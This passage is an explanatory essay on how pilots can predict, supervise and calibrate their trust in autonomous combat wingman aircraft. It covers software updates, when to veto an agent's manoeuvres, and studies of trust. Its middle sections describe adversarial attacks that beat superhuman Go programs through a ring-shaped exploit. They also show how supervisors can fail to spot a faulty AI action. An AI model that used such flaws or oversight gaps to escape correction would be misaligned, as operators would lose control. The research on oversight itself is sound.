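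Combat agents have built much of their record in conditions that a real enemy would not provide. When the X-62A flew its mock dogfight against a crewed F-16, the two aircraft exchanged data directly throughout, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge* (2025). The X-62A has since flown intercepts using its own sensor, which is closer to combat conditions. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told the same outlet that the company's fighter agent wins 99.9% of its engagements. A pilot cannot predict much about a particular mission from that figure without knowing which opponents and conditions it covers.

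Predicting the winner also requires a gap in skill. Nilsson put Centaur's results at 50/50 in 2025, and at those odds even someone who knows the agent's goal and competence exactly can't predict the winner. Even with a large gap, predictions become less certain over a mission with several engagements. An agent that wins 90% of its engagements wins four in a row with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, if the engagements are independent. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, expects that battles could soon be CCA against CCA, C4ISRNET reports, and neither side could then assume that its own agent is the more skilled.

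### Why a wingman must also predict positions

A commander deciding whether to send an agent may need only a good forecast of the outcome. A pilot flying beside the agent needs to predict its next move. That pilot is less like Yudkowsky in the passenger seat than like a motorist in the next lane, who needs to know whether the car is about to change lanes but not whether it will reach the airport.

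Colonel Derek Brannon, who directs the Marine Corps group that plans its future aviation, said in 2025 that the Marines had "a lot to learn" about simply flying a drone next to an F-35 without the two colliding. An unexpected turn could cause a collision within seconds. An aircraft that accelerates sideways at a rate a moves ½at² in t seconds, so at 5 g (about 49 metres per second squared) it moves 25 metres in the first second, 98 metres in two seconds and about 220 in three. If it starts 500 feet (about 150 metres) away, the minimum separation in US training rules, and turns towards the pilot, it crosses the gap in about two and a half seconds, plus the time it takes to roll.

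Air forces can avoid much of this problem by having pilots predict limits instead of manoeuvres. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the US Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use CCAs. In a February 2026 panel discussion, transcribed in AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he described a strike force of 150 aircraft in which the autonomous ones have a block of airspace. Everybody else has to trust them to stay in the block, keep a safe distance, and not stray into another block on the way home. Most of those people will never give a CCA an order, and they don't need to know which way it will roll as long as it stays inside the block. Jensen's unit treats the software much like a student pilot, who must show that they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft before moving on to harder tasks.

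Keeping aircraft in separate blocks of airspace prevents collisions, but a wingman is also supposed to help the pilot. Lieutenant Commander Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter tactics instructor, said in 2025 that the drones may be dozens or even hundreds of miles from the pilot (TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*). They won't collide at that distance, but their positions still matter. Suppose a pilot is relying on a drone's radar to track a target and the drone turns away to avoid a missile. The pilot loses the track, even if turning was the best move for the drone. To work with the drone in this way, the pilot has to predict its plan, meaning roughly where it will be, which way it will point, and for how long. The pilot may have to do this for several drones, since Trevithick reports proposals for three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter.

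### How pilots come to know a wingman

Human wingmen can predict each other because they learn the same manoeuvres and agree before a flight who will do what and how each will respond if, for example, the radio fails. Without this shared preparation, they would be hard to predict too. Jbeily called a naval aviator's wings badge a sign of trust, because it represents training that makes its wearer behave in a standard and predictable way. That training includes hundreds of hours of classes, simulators and flights, according to a 2021 opinion article from the U.S. Naval Institute. The article says aviators come to trust an aircraft through many hours of flying it, built-in tests, and a signature from the person responsible for checking it before flight, so their trust in the machine depends partly on trusting that person.

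Shared training also lets pilots guess what a wingman will do by asking what they themselves would do in the same seat. Yudkowsky has to guess Kasparov's chess moves the same way, by looking for the best move he himself can find, and he guesses poorly because Kasparov sees better ones. This method is no more reliable with an agent that never had a pilot's training, so the pilot has to build a mental model of it from experience or get one from somebody else.

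A useful mental model of an agent should include the situations in which it fails, but doesn't have to include its reasons. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of knowledge in *Beyond Accuracy* by having online workers decide, case after case, whether to accept a simulated AI adviser's recommendation. The researchers called the line between the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong its error boundary. People worked better with the AI when this boundary was simple to describe and when the AI failed consistently beyond it.

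A pilot can learn an agent's error boundary, the conditions under which it fails, more easily if the agent always loses when its data link is down than if it sometimes loses when it is low, slow and facing two opponents. If the second agent loses less often overall, a buyer who compares win rates would choose it, but a pilot who has to decide when to rely on the agent might be better off with the first.

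### What an update does to a pilot's expectations

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion paper by Bansal and colleagues, examined what happens when an AI changes after people have learned its weaknesses. In the experiments, an update could make the AI more accurate but the human–AI team less effective. This happened when the new version made errors in cases the old version had handled well, and people kept trusting it in those cases.

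In an invented air combat example, a flight leader assigns each of 100 engagements to either an agent or a crewed fighter that wins 60% of the time. The agent would win all 80 engagements at high altitude and lose all 20 at low altitude. The leader knows this and gives the low-altitude engagements to the crewed fighter, which wins 12 of them. After an update, the agent would win all 20 low-altitude engagements but lose 10 of the 80 at high altitude, all against opponents who jam its radar.

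| | Wins if the agent flies all 100 | Wins with the leader assigning |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, leader knows its weakness | 80 | 80 + 12 = 92 |
| New version, leader expects the old weakness | 90 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| New version, leader knows its weakness | 90 | 90 + 6 = 96 |

The team has ten fewer wins after the update, even though the agent itself has improved by ten. Nothing is wrong with the update itself, and a short briefing about jamming would have taken the team to 96 wins.

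Bansal and colleagues proposed a compatibility score for updates, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example it is 70/80, or 87.5%. Developers can raise the score by adding a penalty during training for errors that the old version didn't make, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. The experiments used simple cases on a screen, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a cockpit. But a pilot has fewer chances than those workers to discover that something has changed, and discovering it through a mistake has worse consequences.

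The US Air Force intends to change its CCA software often. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its purchases of fighters, told the AFA panel that the software delivered on day one will be only a first version, and that the contracts reward companies for acting on operators' feedback. Jensen hopes that a pilot will one day complain about an agent's behaviour after a flight and find it fixed the next morning, but conceded that this "might be a little ways off." Testers already do something similar. Kendall described a flight in an AI-modified F-16 whose testers would run a million simulations overnight, adjust the software and fly again the next day.

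An overnight fix would help the pilot who asked for it, but pilots in the next squadron might not know that anyone had complained. Retraining a neural network to change one behaviour can also change others, so the agent could surprise the first pilot too.

Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force Warfare Center, told the panel that a common interface should let an F-22 use updated software immediately. The interface solves the problem of sending commands, but pilots still need a way to predict what the agent will do with them. They may also forget more easily that the agent has changed if the screen looks the same. When the moderator asked how the Air Force would train people to adapt, Epperson answered, "We're not there yet," and said he expected the software to change quite a bit before it enters service.

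The Naval Institute article suggests certifying software more like a pilot. Each certificate would cover one combination of software, aircraft and mission, much as qualifying on the F/A-18 doesn't qualify a pilot to fly the P-8 patrol aircraft. Specialists would approve each new version before squadrons received it. This would give pilots some grounds for relying on a version they had never flown with, but it would also rule out many overnight fixes. The Air Force could give test units new versions daily and ordinary squadrons fewer, larger updates, each with a briefing on what had got worse.

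### Building familiarity in simulators and in the air

Officials who discussed trust in 2026 mostly recommended practice. They run the CCA programme or have championed it, and they offered little data to support their opinions. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports Kendall's view that simulations and training exercises are the next step. Kendall considers simulators with people in the cockpits the best tool for learning to use the aircraft, because they allow more trials.

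A pilot can fly many missions with an agent without seeing its rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous in one mission out of 100, a pilot who has flown 40 missions with it has only a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of having seen it happen. Reaching 95% takes about 300 missions. Hardly any pilot will fly that many real missions with one version of an agent, but a group of pilots could fly 300 simulated ones and share what they saw, although they would see only the failures that the simulator can produce.

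Kendall also said that in simulations, forces with CCAs soundly beat those without them and lose no crewed fighters. That may persuade pilots that the drones are worth having, but they could believe his claim and still have no idea where their own drone will go next.

According to Helfrich, pilots who were new to the control interface wanted every piece of information and control over every detail. After watching the software do a task hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and began to give it "plays", short commands that each stand for a whole sequence of actions. A play lets the pilot and the agent work from a common plan, which cooperation at long range requires. But complacent pilots would also ask to see less. To tell whether pilots understand the agent or have become complacent, someone would have to ask them when it is likely to fail and check their answers.

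Simulator practice is useful only if the real aircraft behaves the same way. Helfrich said that both companies' mission software had so far flown as it did in simulation, although the teams were still learning to account for wind. Lieutenant General Cropsey wants people to make their mistakes in simulation before anyone risks their life. Jbeily agreed in 2025 that much of the training would have to be simulated, but insisted on some live flying. The Navy already has its pilots fire real missiles at target drones so that they are comfortable doing it in combat.

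AIN (2026) reported in August that Jensen's unit had flown Anduril's YFQ-44 alongside crewed fighters during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Jensen said the aim was to operate the aircraft outside a traditional test environment and keep learning (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). In October, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had given a YFQ-44 high-level directives from the air. Jensen also wants CCAs in Red Flag, the Air Force's large combat exercise, as soon as possible. Kendall worries that the service will treat early setbacks there as an excuse to retreat. For the pilots, though, a setback could be the most useful part of the exercise, because it would teach them something about where the agent fails.

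Even pilots who practice regularly with CCAs may not know the one they fly with. Jensen expects dozens of people to deal with a single CCA in a day, and Epperson expects pilots to pass control of it back and forth. A pilot could take over a drone mid-mission without ever having flown with it, and its software could be several versions newer than the one they last saw. Human wingmen from different squadrons can work together the first time they meet because they trained to the same standard. A pilot who takes over an unfamiliar CCA will have to rely on what others have learned about that software version, in a summary short enough to absorb before the fight.

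## Telling a superior manoeuvre from a faulty one

A pilot who takes over a drone with unfamiliar software may see it roll upside down and dive away from the formation. The pilot can let it continue or cancel the manoeuvre. A good tactic that pilots have missed can look just as wrong as one that exploits a flaw in the simulator, so the pilot may not be able to tell from appearance alone whether to cancel.

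For this decision, a manoeuvre is faulty if it leaves the pilot's side worse off on average than whatever the aircraft would do after a veto. Otherwise it is sound. The definition uses the average because luck can make a sound manoeuvre fail or a faulty one succeed.

### How much strangeness counts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of an agent's manoeuvres are faulty, and that 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones look strange to the pilot. In 1,000 manoeuvres, 20 are faulty, and 16 of those look strange. The other 980 are sound, and 196 of those look strange. Only 16 of the 212 strange-looking manoeuvres, or about 7.5%, are therefore faulty.

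The calculation uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. If f is the share of manoeuvres that are faulty, a the share of faulty ones that look strange, and b the share of sound ones that look strange, then

P(faulty | strange) = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Strangeness raises the probability that a manoeuvre is faulty from 2% to 7.5%. It is still weak evidence of a fault, because sound manoeuvres are so much more common that the fifth of them that look strange far outnumber the faulty ones. A pilot who vetoed every strange manoeuvre would cancel about 12 sound ones for each faulty one caught, and would still miss the 4 faulty ones that looked ordinary.

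| Situation | Strange and faulty, per 1,000 | Strange and sound, per 1,000 | Chance that a strange manoeuvre is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot new to the agent | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| Pilot has learned its sound manoeuvres | 16 | 19.6 | 45% |
| Pilot has stopped being surprised by anything | 1.6 | 19.6 | 7.5% |
| Pilot new to the agent, 20% of manoeuvres faulty | 160 | 160 | 50% |

As a pilot becomes familiar with an agent, a strange-looking manoeuvre can become a much better sign of a fault. If the pilot learns to recognise most of the agent's sound manoeuvres, so that only 2% of them still look strange, the chance that a strange one is faulty rises to about 45%. This works only if faulty manoeuvres continue to look strange. If the pilot gets used to those as well, and notices only 8% of them, the chance drops back to 7.5% and most faults go unnoticed, though this pilot would say, just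 as the first would, that the agent no longer surprises them.

The last row of the table covers an agent in a situation its training didn't prepare it for. The pilot is no better at telling sound manoeuvres from faulty ones, but faults are ten times as common, so a strange manoeuvre is as likely to be faulty as sound. A pilot who knows that the agent has just lost its data link should therefore be more suspicious of an odd turn than if the link were working.

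### When a veto pays

Whether to cancel also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the chance that the manoeuvre is faulty, H the harm that a veto avoids if it is, and C the cost of the veto if the manoeuvre was sound. On average, a veto pays when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

H / C > (1 − p) / p

At 7.5%, a veto is worthwhile only if the harm it avoids is more than about 12 times the harm a wrong veto causes. At 45%, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times. A veto that comes too late avoids no harm, so it can't be worthwhile.

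The missiles in the Have Remy flights were simulated, so cancelling a sound turn lost only a test point. Cancelling a faulty one might have prevented an accident with a real crew aboard. If the accident is 100 times as bad as the lost test point, a veto is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above about 1%. With the invented numbers, the crew should cancel every strange manoeuvre and allow the ordinary-looking ones, since only about 0.5% of those are faulty.

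With a real missile approaching, cancelling a sound evasive turn could lose the aircraft, and so could allowing a faulty one. These losses, H and C, are then about equal, so a veto is worthwhile only if the manoeuvre is more likely than not to be faulty. For a new pilot, strangeness alone is far from enough evidence of that. A safety pilot may have learned to switch the agent off at the first surprise, which is the right habit for testing but a bad one for combat.

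If the drone is turning towards the pilot's own aircraft, cancelling the turn makes sense even when it is probably sound, because a collision could kill the pilot, while a wrong veto might leave the drone in a worse position.

### Two games from AlphaGo's match

To estimate how often strange manoeuvres are faulty, someone must identify the faulty ones. This is hard in air combat but easier in Go and chess, where complete records exist and stronger programs can review every move.

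In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo won four games to one. Two of the five games contain the best-known examples of a strange move that was good and strange moves that were bad.

In the second game, AlphaGo played its 37th move in a largely open area on the right of the board. One commentator at first took it for a mistake. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), the commentators agreed almost unanimously that no human would play it, and Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and later lost the game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, which measures how unusual the move was, not whether it was good. AlphaGo could depart from human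 habits because, as Google DeepMind explains, it studied thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself.

AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, since a strong player can win despite a weak move. Better evidence came later from KataGo, a stronger program that anyone can download. AI Sensei's review *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) shows that KataGo would have made one exchange of moves first and then played the same move.

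In the fourth game, Lee's 78th move surprised everybody. Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the match, called it "really brilliant", according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). AlphaGo answered badly and then played several moves that baffled the experts. *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result* reports that the commentators wondered whether these were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually succeed. They had reason to hesitate after move 37, but this time the moves were mistakes, and AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

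AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning gave no early warning. WFDD's *After three losses master Go player scores win against computer* reports that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, said the estimate was around 70% when AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79 and fell sharply only at move 87. The position wasn't lost for AlphaGo when Lee played his famous move. When AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) analysed the game with KataGo, a newer program, KataGo kept a comfortable lead.

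Even AlphaGo's developers couldn't always tell a good move from a mistake. Early in the fifth game, which AlphaGo won, it played a move that Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described as looking like a mistake but possibly "a creative and effective new move". DW quotes him as saying that AlphaGo seemed to have made "quite a big mistake".

Experts reacted in much the same way to AlphaGo's good move in game 2 and its bad moves in game 4, so how odd a move looked was little help in telling them apart. In game 4, however, Lee had just created a position that AlphaGo misjudged, which made faults more common, in the terms of the Bayes example. This interpretation relies on hindsight and only two games, but it suggests that a pilot should pay at least as much attention to what has just happened to the agent as to how odd its response looks.

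### Superhuman programs with blind spots

Faults might become too rare to worry about once an agent is good enough. Go programs are now far better than any human. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had an Elo rating (a score that predicts who will win) above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the standard Elo formula, a human rated 3,900 would win about one in 1,600 games against it.

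Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* how misleading such an average can be. They trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's. The program loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo does not detect that the group is in danger until it is too late to save it.

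KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before it lost the group. More calculation helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware. A cockpit display of an agent's confidence would not help with a failure like this, because the displayed confidence would also be wrong.

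People had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited this weakness before they did. Years of normal use may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will do against an enemy looking for its flaws. After the researchers found the flaw, a Go expert on the team learned to exploit it by studying the attacker's games. The expert then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help, in some cases after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

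KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, which stopped the original attacker. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained an attacker, which then won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched deeply. They also ran nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. A new attacker then won 81% of its games against the final defender, with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. When the defender searched eight times as many positions per move, that attacker won only 4%, so the training did help. A Go program they built around a different kind of neural network lost 78% of its games to an adapted attacker.

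Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the same ring. People can easily explain to a beginner how to avoid it, but the programs learned to defend against particular versions rather than the ring in general, even though defending against any one fixed attack was easy. Similarly, an air force that finds a dangerous manoeuvre in a debrief and retrains the agent overnight may remove that manoeuvre but leave a similar one in place.

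KataGo also makes mistakes against opponents that weren't trained to exploit it. *Analyzing KataGo*, a 2024 thesis from the University of Alberta, tested it on endgames simple enough for another program to calculate perfect play. The thesis reports a success rate of 90.8%, or about one failure in every eleven matches.

A combat agent may have no flaw comparable to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues' attacker also needed a copy of its victim to train against, which an enemy air force would not normally have. Used unchanged against two other superhuman programs, the attacker won only 6.1% and 3.5% of its games. But Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from self-play, which is also how Centaur learns. An agent that wins nearly all its simulated fights may still be unreliable in unusual situations.

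### Can experts learn to judge such play?

The Go expert who beat KataGo had learned to recognise one class of failure. Recognising a superior move is a different skill, and in the Bayes example it is the one that reduces false alarms.

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in its network that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

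When AlphaZero considers a position, it looks ahead along many possible lines of play and prefers some to others. The researchers recorded the network's internal activity z⁺ along a preferred line and z⁻ along a worse one. They then looked for a list of numbers v, as sparse as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a v represents something that is more present in the good line than in the bad one, and the researchers called it a concept. To check that a concept was useful, they tried to teach it to a weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, and this stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped another 27.1% of the remainder because these didn't seem sufficiently different from what already appears in human games.

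Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of the surviving concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The four grandmasters' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Overall, they solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's moves and 47% afterwards. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

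AlphaZero's play can look wrong to someone who cannot see the continuation, as one chess puzzle shows. A grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, let a pawn attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This looks like a wasted move, but it tempts the opponent to advance a pawn that had been protecting the king. AlphaZero could then sacrifice its queen later in the game and come out ahead, which would not work if the pawn had stayed in place.

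The study is encouraging, but it is small and had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier, or the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for odd moves. The filtering also gave the grandmasters an unusually teachable selection of AlphaZero's ideas. Even then, some of the best players in history missed more than half of the new puzzles.

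A more serious limitation for judging combat agents is that an answer counted as correct if it matched what AlphaZero would play. The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often, but they were not tested on positions where it was wrong to see whether they would still object. The study suggests that experts can lower b in the Bayes example, the share of sound moves that look strange, but it doesn't show what happens to a, the share of faulty moves that look strange.

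There is much more data on Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the study compared the player's chance of winning, as estimated by KataGo, with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. If the best move would have given a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player scored 97 out of 100.

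Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game. These novel moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves before superhuman AI, but only about 0.09 points worse afterwards, even though the other moves had improved too. A professional in 1990 who suspected that an unfamiliar move was slightly inferior would have been right on average, but by 2021 there was much less reason to suspect this.

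Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement, so they seem to have learned something more general. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Moves after the 20th had also improved, though by that point 99% of games had reached a position with no precedent. Players also replied better just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred play.

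Access to a Go program seems to have helped players more than seeing one win. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, reports that Go players' decisions started to improve only when a free program became available in early 2017, about a year after AlphaGo's match. South Korean players who were doing military service and couldn't use such programs showed no significant improvement. This favours giving pilots a simulator in which they can try their own alternatives, rather than a recording of what the agent did.

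The benefits may also be uneven. Lee Sedol said in July 2026 that the strongest Go players make the best use of AI and that the gap between them and other players has widened, according to the South Korean newspaper report *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (서울신문, 2026). If the same holds in aviation, experienced test pilots could learn to judge an agent well long before ordinary squadron pilots do. The test pilots' confidence in the agent would then be a poor guide to how well others can supervise it.

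All of this evidence relies on programs to judge human play. Shin and colleagues' scores measure how far professionals' play moved towards the moves KataGo rates highly, and KataGo can estimate its chance of winning at more than 99% in a game it is about to lose. Such errors probably don't matter much across millions of ordinary opening moves, but would matter a lot in the rare positions where a supervisor most needs to disagree with the program.

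### From the board to the cockpit

Go and chess players learned to judge strange moves under much better conditions than pilots will have. Lee could think about move 37 for 12 minutes, whereas a pilot may have a few seconds. The chess grandmasters could examine each puzzle at length, and professional Go players have had nearly ten years with programs they can use to analyse any position.

Unlike two Go players, who both see the whole board, a pilot and an agent may have different information. An agent that turns away from apparently empty sky may have detected a missile that isn't on the pilot's display, or it may be reacting to a false radar signal. The pilot sees the same turn in both cases. Practice at judging tactics won't help them tell which it is, but better information about what the agent has detected might.

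A reviewer of a Go game can restore the exact position and try a different move under the same rules. After a flight, the nearest equivalent is to recreate the engagement in a simulator. If the agent learned a bad tactic because the same simulator models missiles badly, replaying the engagement there will make the tactic look good again. An independently built simulator would be a better check, just as KataGo evaluated move 37 more reliably than AlphaGo did.

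Go also has an undisputed measure of success. As Dean points out, its rules are deterministic and its only reward is a win or a loss at the end. In air combat, people first have to agree how bad it is to lose a drone, use up the last missile or let an enemy escape. Two experts who predict the same outcome from a manoeuvre can still disagree about whether it is faulty.

Pilots can spot some faulty manoeuvres more easily than a beginner at Go can spot a position that is about to collapse. Any pilot can see that an aircraft is diving towards the ground and will soon be too low to pull out. Pilots are much less likely to notice when an agent gives up a good firing position or flies competently towards a trap.

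Researchers could measure how well pilots tell superior manoeuvres from faulty ones by showing them simulated manoeuvres, some from the current agent and some from early versions with known faults, and asking which ones they would cancel. The percentages of faulty and sound manoeuvres that pilots cancelled would replace the invented 80% and 20%. Pilots might still do worse in service, because the test can only include kinds of fault that somebody has already found.

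## Measuring and adjusting pilots' trust

A pilot who can't tell whether an agent's strange manoeuvre is sound must still decide whether to leave the agent in control, and usually relies on how much they trust it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definition of trust many aviation studies have adopted, Lee and See argue that trust guides people's behaviour when a system is too complex for them to understand fully. Learned combat agents fit that description well, so researchers have tried to measure how much pilots trust them and to adjust that trust when it is too high or too low.

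### Trust and reliance

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust, their trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. A pilot who trusts an agent may still fly by hand because there is no time to switch it on, and one who distrusts it may leave it on because they are too busy to take over. Researchers can observe reliance directly, but they have to infer trust and often get it wrong.

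Misuse means relying on a system when one shouldn't, and disuse means failing to use it when one should. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew didn't notice a navigation fault and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators showed disuse by rejecting automated controllers that could have helped them.

A pilot's trust in an agent can be right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when the system's ability does. For example, a pilot might expect an agent to win 70% of its fights at any altitude, when it wins 90% at high altitude and 50% at low altitude. Lee and See also describe trust as more or less specific. A pilot with specific trust might rely on an agent's flying but not its choice of targets, or rely on it less as soon as its data link fails.

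People base their trust in a system on what it has done, how it works and why its designers built it, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Pilots can learn a combat agent's record and purpose, but if the agent is a neural network, they can learn little about how it works. Lee and See report that trust is more fragile when it rests on only one of the three. A pilot who knows only an agent's win rate might therefore lose confidence in the agent after one alarming turn, even if the turn was sound.

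### A test for over-trust and under-trust

Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a set of slides from the US company SoarTech, presents a test that Okamura and Yamada had published in 2020. It uses three probabilities:

- P_auto is the chance that the agent will succeed at the task.
- P_man is the chance that the pilot would succeed by hand.
- P_trust is the pilot's own estimate of P_auto.

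The pilot over-trusts the agent if P_trust > P_man > P_auto, meaning they think the agent is better than they are when it is worse. The pilot under-trusts the agent if P_trust < P_man < P_auto. The table uses invented numbers to apply the test to a pilot who would win 60% of fights flying by hand.

| P_man | P_auto | P_trust | Result of the test | Wins lost per 100 fights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 75% | Over-trust | 15 |
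| 60% | 75% | 45% | Under-trust | 15 |
| 60% | 90% | 65% | Neither | 0 |
| 60% | 59% | 61% | Over-trust | 1 |

The last column assumes that the pilot hands over whenever P_trust is higher than P_man. The loss from a wrong choice is the difference between P_man and P_auto. In the third row, the pilot underestimates the agent by 25 percentage points but still makes the right choice. In the fourth, the pilot's estimate is off by only two points, but the choice is wrong, though it hardly matters. The test therefore detects trust that leads to a bad decision, which is a narrower problem than trust that doesn't match the agent's ability.

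The test also ignores how good pilots think they are. Suppose a pilot would win 50% of fights by hand but believes the figure is 80%, and correctly estimates that the agent would win 70%. The test detects no problem, because P_trust and P_auto are both above P_man. But the pilot will take control and lose 20 more fights in every 100 than the agent would. This pilot needs to learn how well they fly by hand, since their estimate of the agent is already correct.

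All three numbers are hard to obtain in flight. P_auto has to come from the agent's record in similar situations, if it has one. P_man changes from moment to moment, because a pilot who takes over halfway through a manoeuvre is less likely to succeed than one who has flown the whole fight. Nobody can fly a CCA by hand, so for a pilot directing one, P_man has to mean the chance of success with whatever the aircraft does after a veto.

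### Measuring trust during a dogfight

In DARPA's ACE programme, SoarTech led the first phase of research on pilots' trust, working with Collins Aerospace, Raytheon and a University of Iowa laboratory. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), the team modelled each pilot's trust from their interactions with the system and their physiological responses. It planned to later compare that trust with the agent's actual abilities.

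Researchers from Iowa and Collins tried out such measurements with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*). An agent controlled the pilot's own aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a separate task as mission manager. The researchers identified three possible indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the agent, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's mental workload. They used conventional trust questionnaires to validate the indicators.

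This was an important step, because most earlier studies had asked people about their trust afterwards, and none had looked at dogfighting. But Highland and colleagues left it to future work to decide whether the trust they measured was appropriate, too high or too low. They did not compare their substitute for P_trust with the other two probabilities, and the substitute isn't itself a probability. A pilot who checks the agent twice as often as a colleague may well trust it less, but we can't tell from this whether the pilot expects it to win 40% or 80% of the time.

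Each indicator can also change for reasons other than trust. A pilot who disengages the agent may have spotted a mistake. Workload may rise because the fight is getting harder. Thompson (2022) investigated this possibility in *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* by looking at factors such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the pilot's other tasks.

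A later experiment from the same Iowa laboratory tested an attention-calibration system meant to improve how pilots divide their attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had participants do combat-related tasks other than flying during live air combat manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it on, they did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload.

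Better performance with less effort would help a pilot who has to manage a wider battle. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the participants may already have trusted the agents enough. The agents' control of the aircraft was also only simulated, and a participant might watch an agent more closely if its next mistake could crash the aircraft with them in it.

### Gaze, heart rate and questionnaires

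Eye tracking is attractive because it doesn't interrupt the pilot, but a long look at one part of a display can mean either that the pilot is calmly using its information or that they are worried about it.

*Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a program could infer trust from gaze. Participants directed simulated drones in a search for tornado survivors, and the system recommended flight paths, some good and some leading through no-fly zones. About every 30 to 60 seconds, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited 31 people and analysed data from 22, after excluding three who didn't follow the instructions and six whose ratings varied too little. On average, people's gaze was more scattered before they reported low trust.

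Gibbs and colleagues then trained programs to classify each 30-second gaze pattern as showing low or high trust. The best was right 76% of the time. It identified essentially all of the low-trust cases, and 76% of its "low trust" labels were correct. A program that labelled every case "low trust" would get the same scores if 76% of the cases were low, so these figures are poor evidence that the gaze data helped. A model meant to work on people who weren't in its training data performed badly, so each new pilot would have to supply their own training data.

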